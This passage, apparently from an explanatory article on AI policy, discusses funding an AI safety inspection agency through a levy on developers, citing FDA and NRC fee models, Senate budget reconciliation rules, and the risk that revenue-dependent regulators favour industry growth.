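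Other industries already pay for their own inspection. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses.

Faivre and Cen also point out that a levy may be easier to pass than a safety law. A Senate procedure called budget reconciliation allows tax bills to pass with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress might therefore be able to pass the levy this way, but not a law letting inspectors enter a developer's offices or stop a release.

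An agency that depends on AI revenue would have a reason to want the industry to grow. Its budget would also fall if AI sales fell, perhaps just as developers were cutting their own safety teams. A fixed annual budget, with surplus from good years held in reserve, would protect inspectors from both problems.
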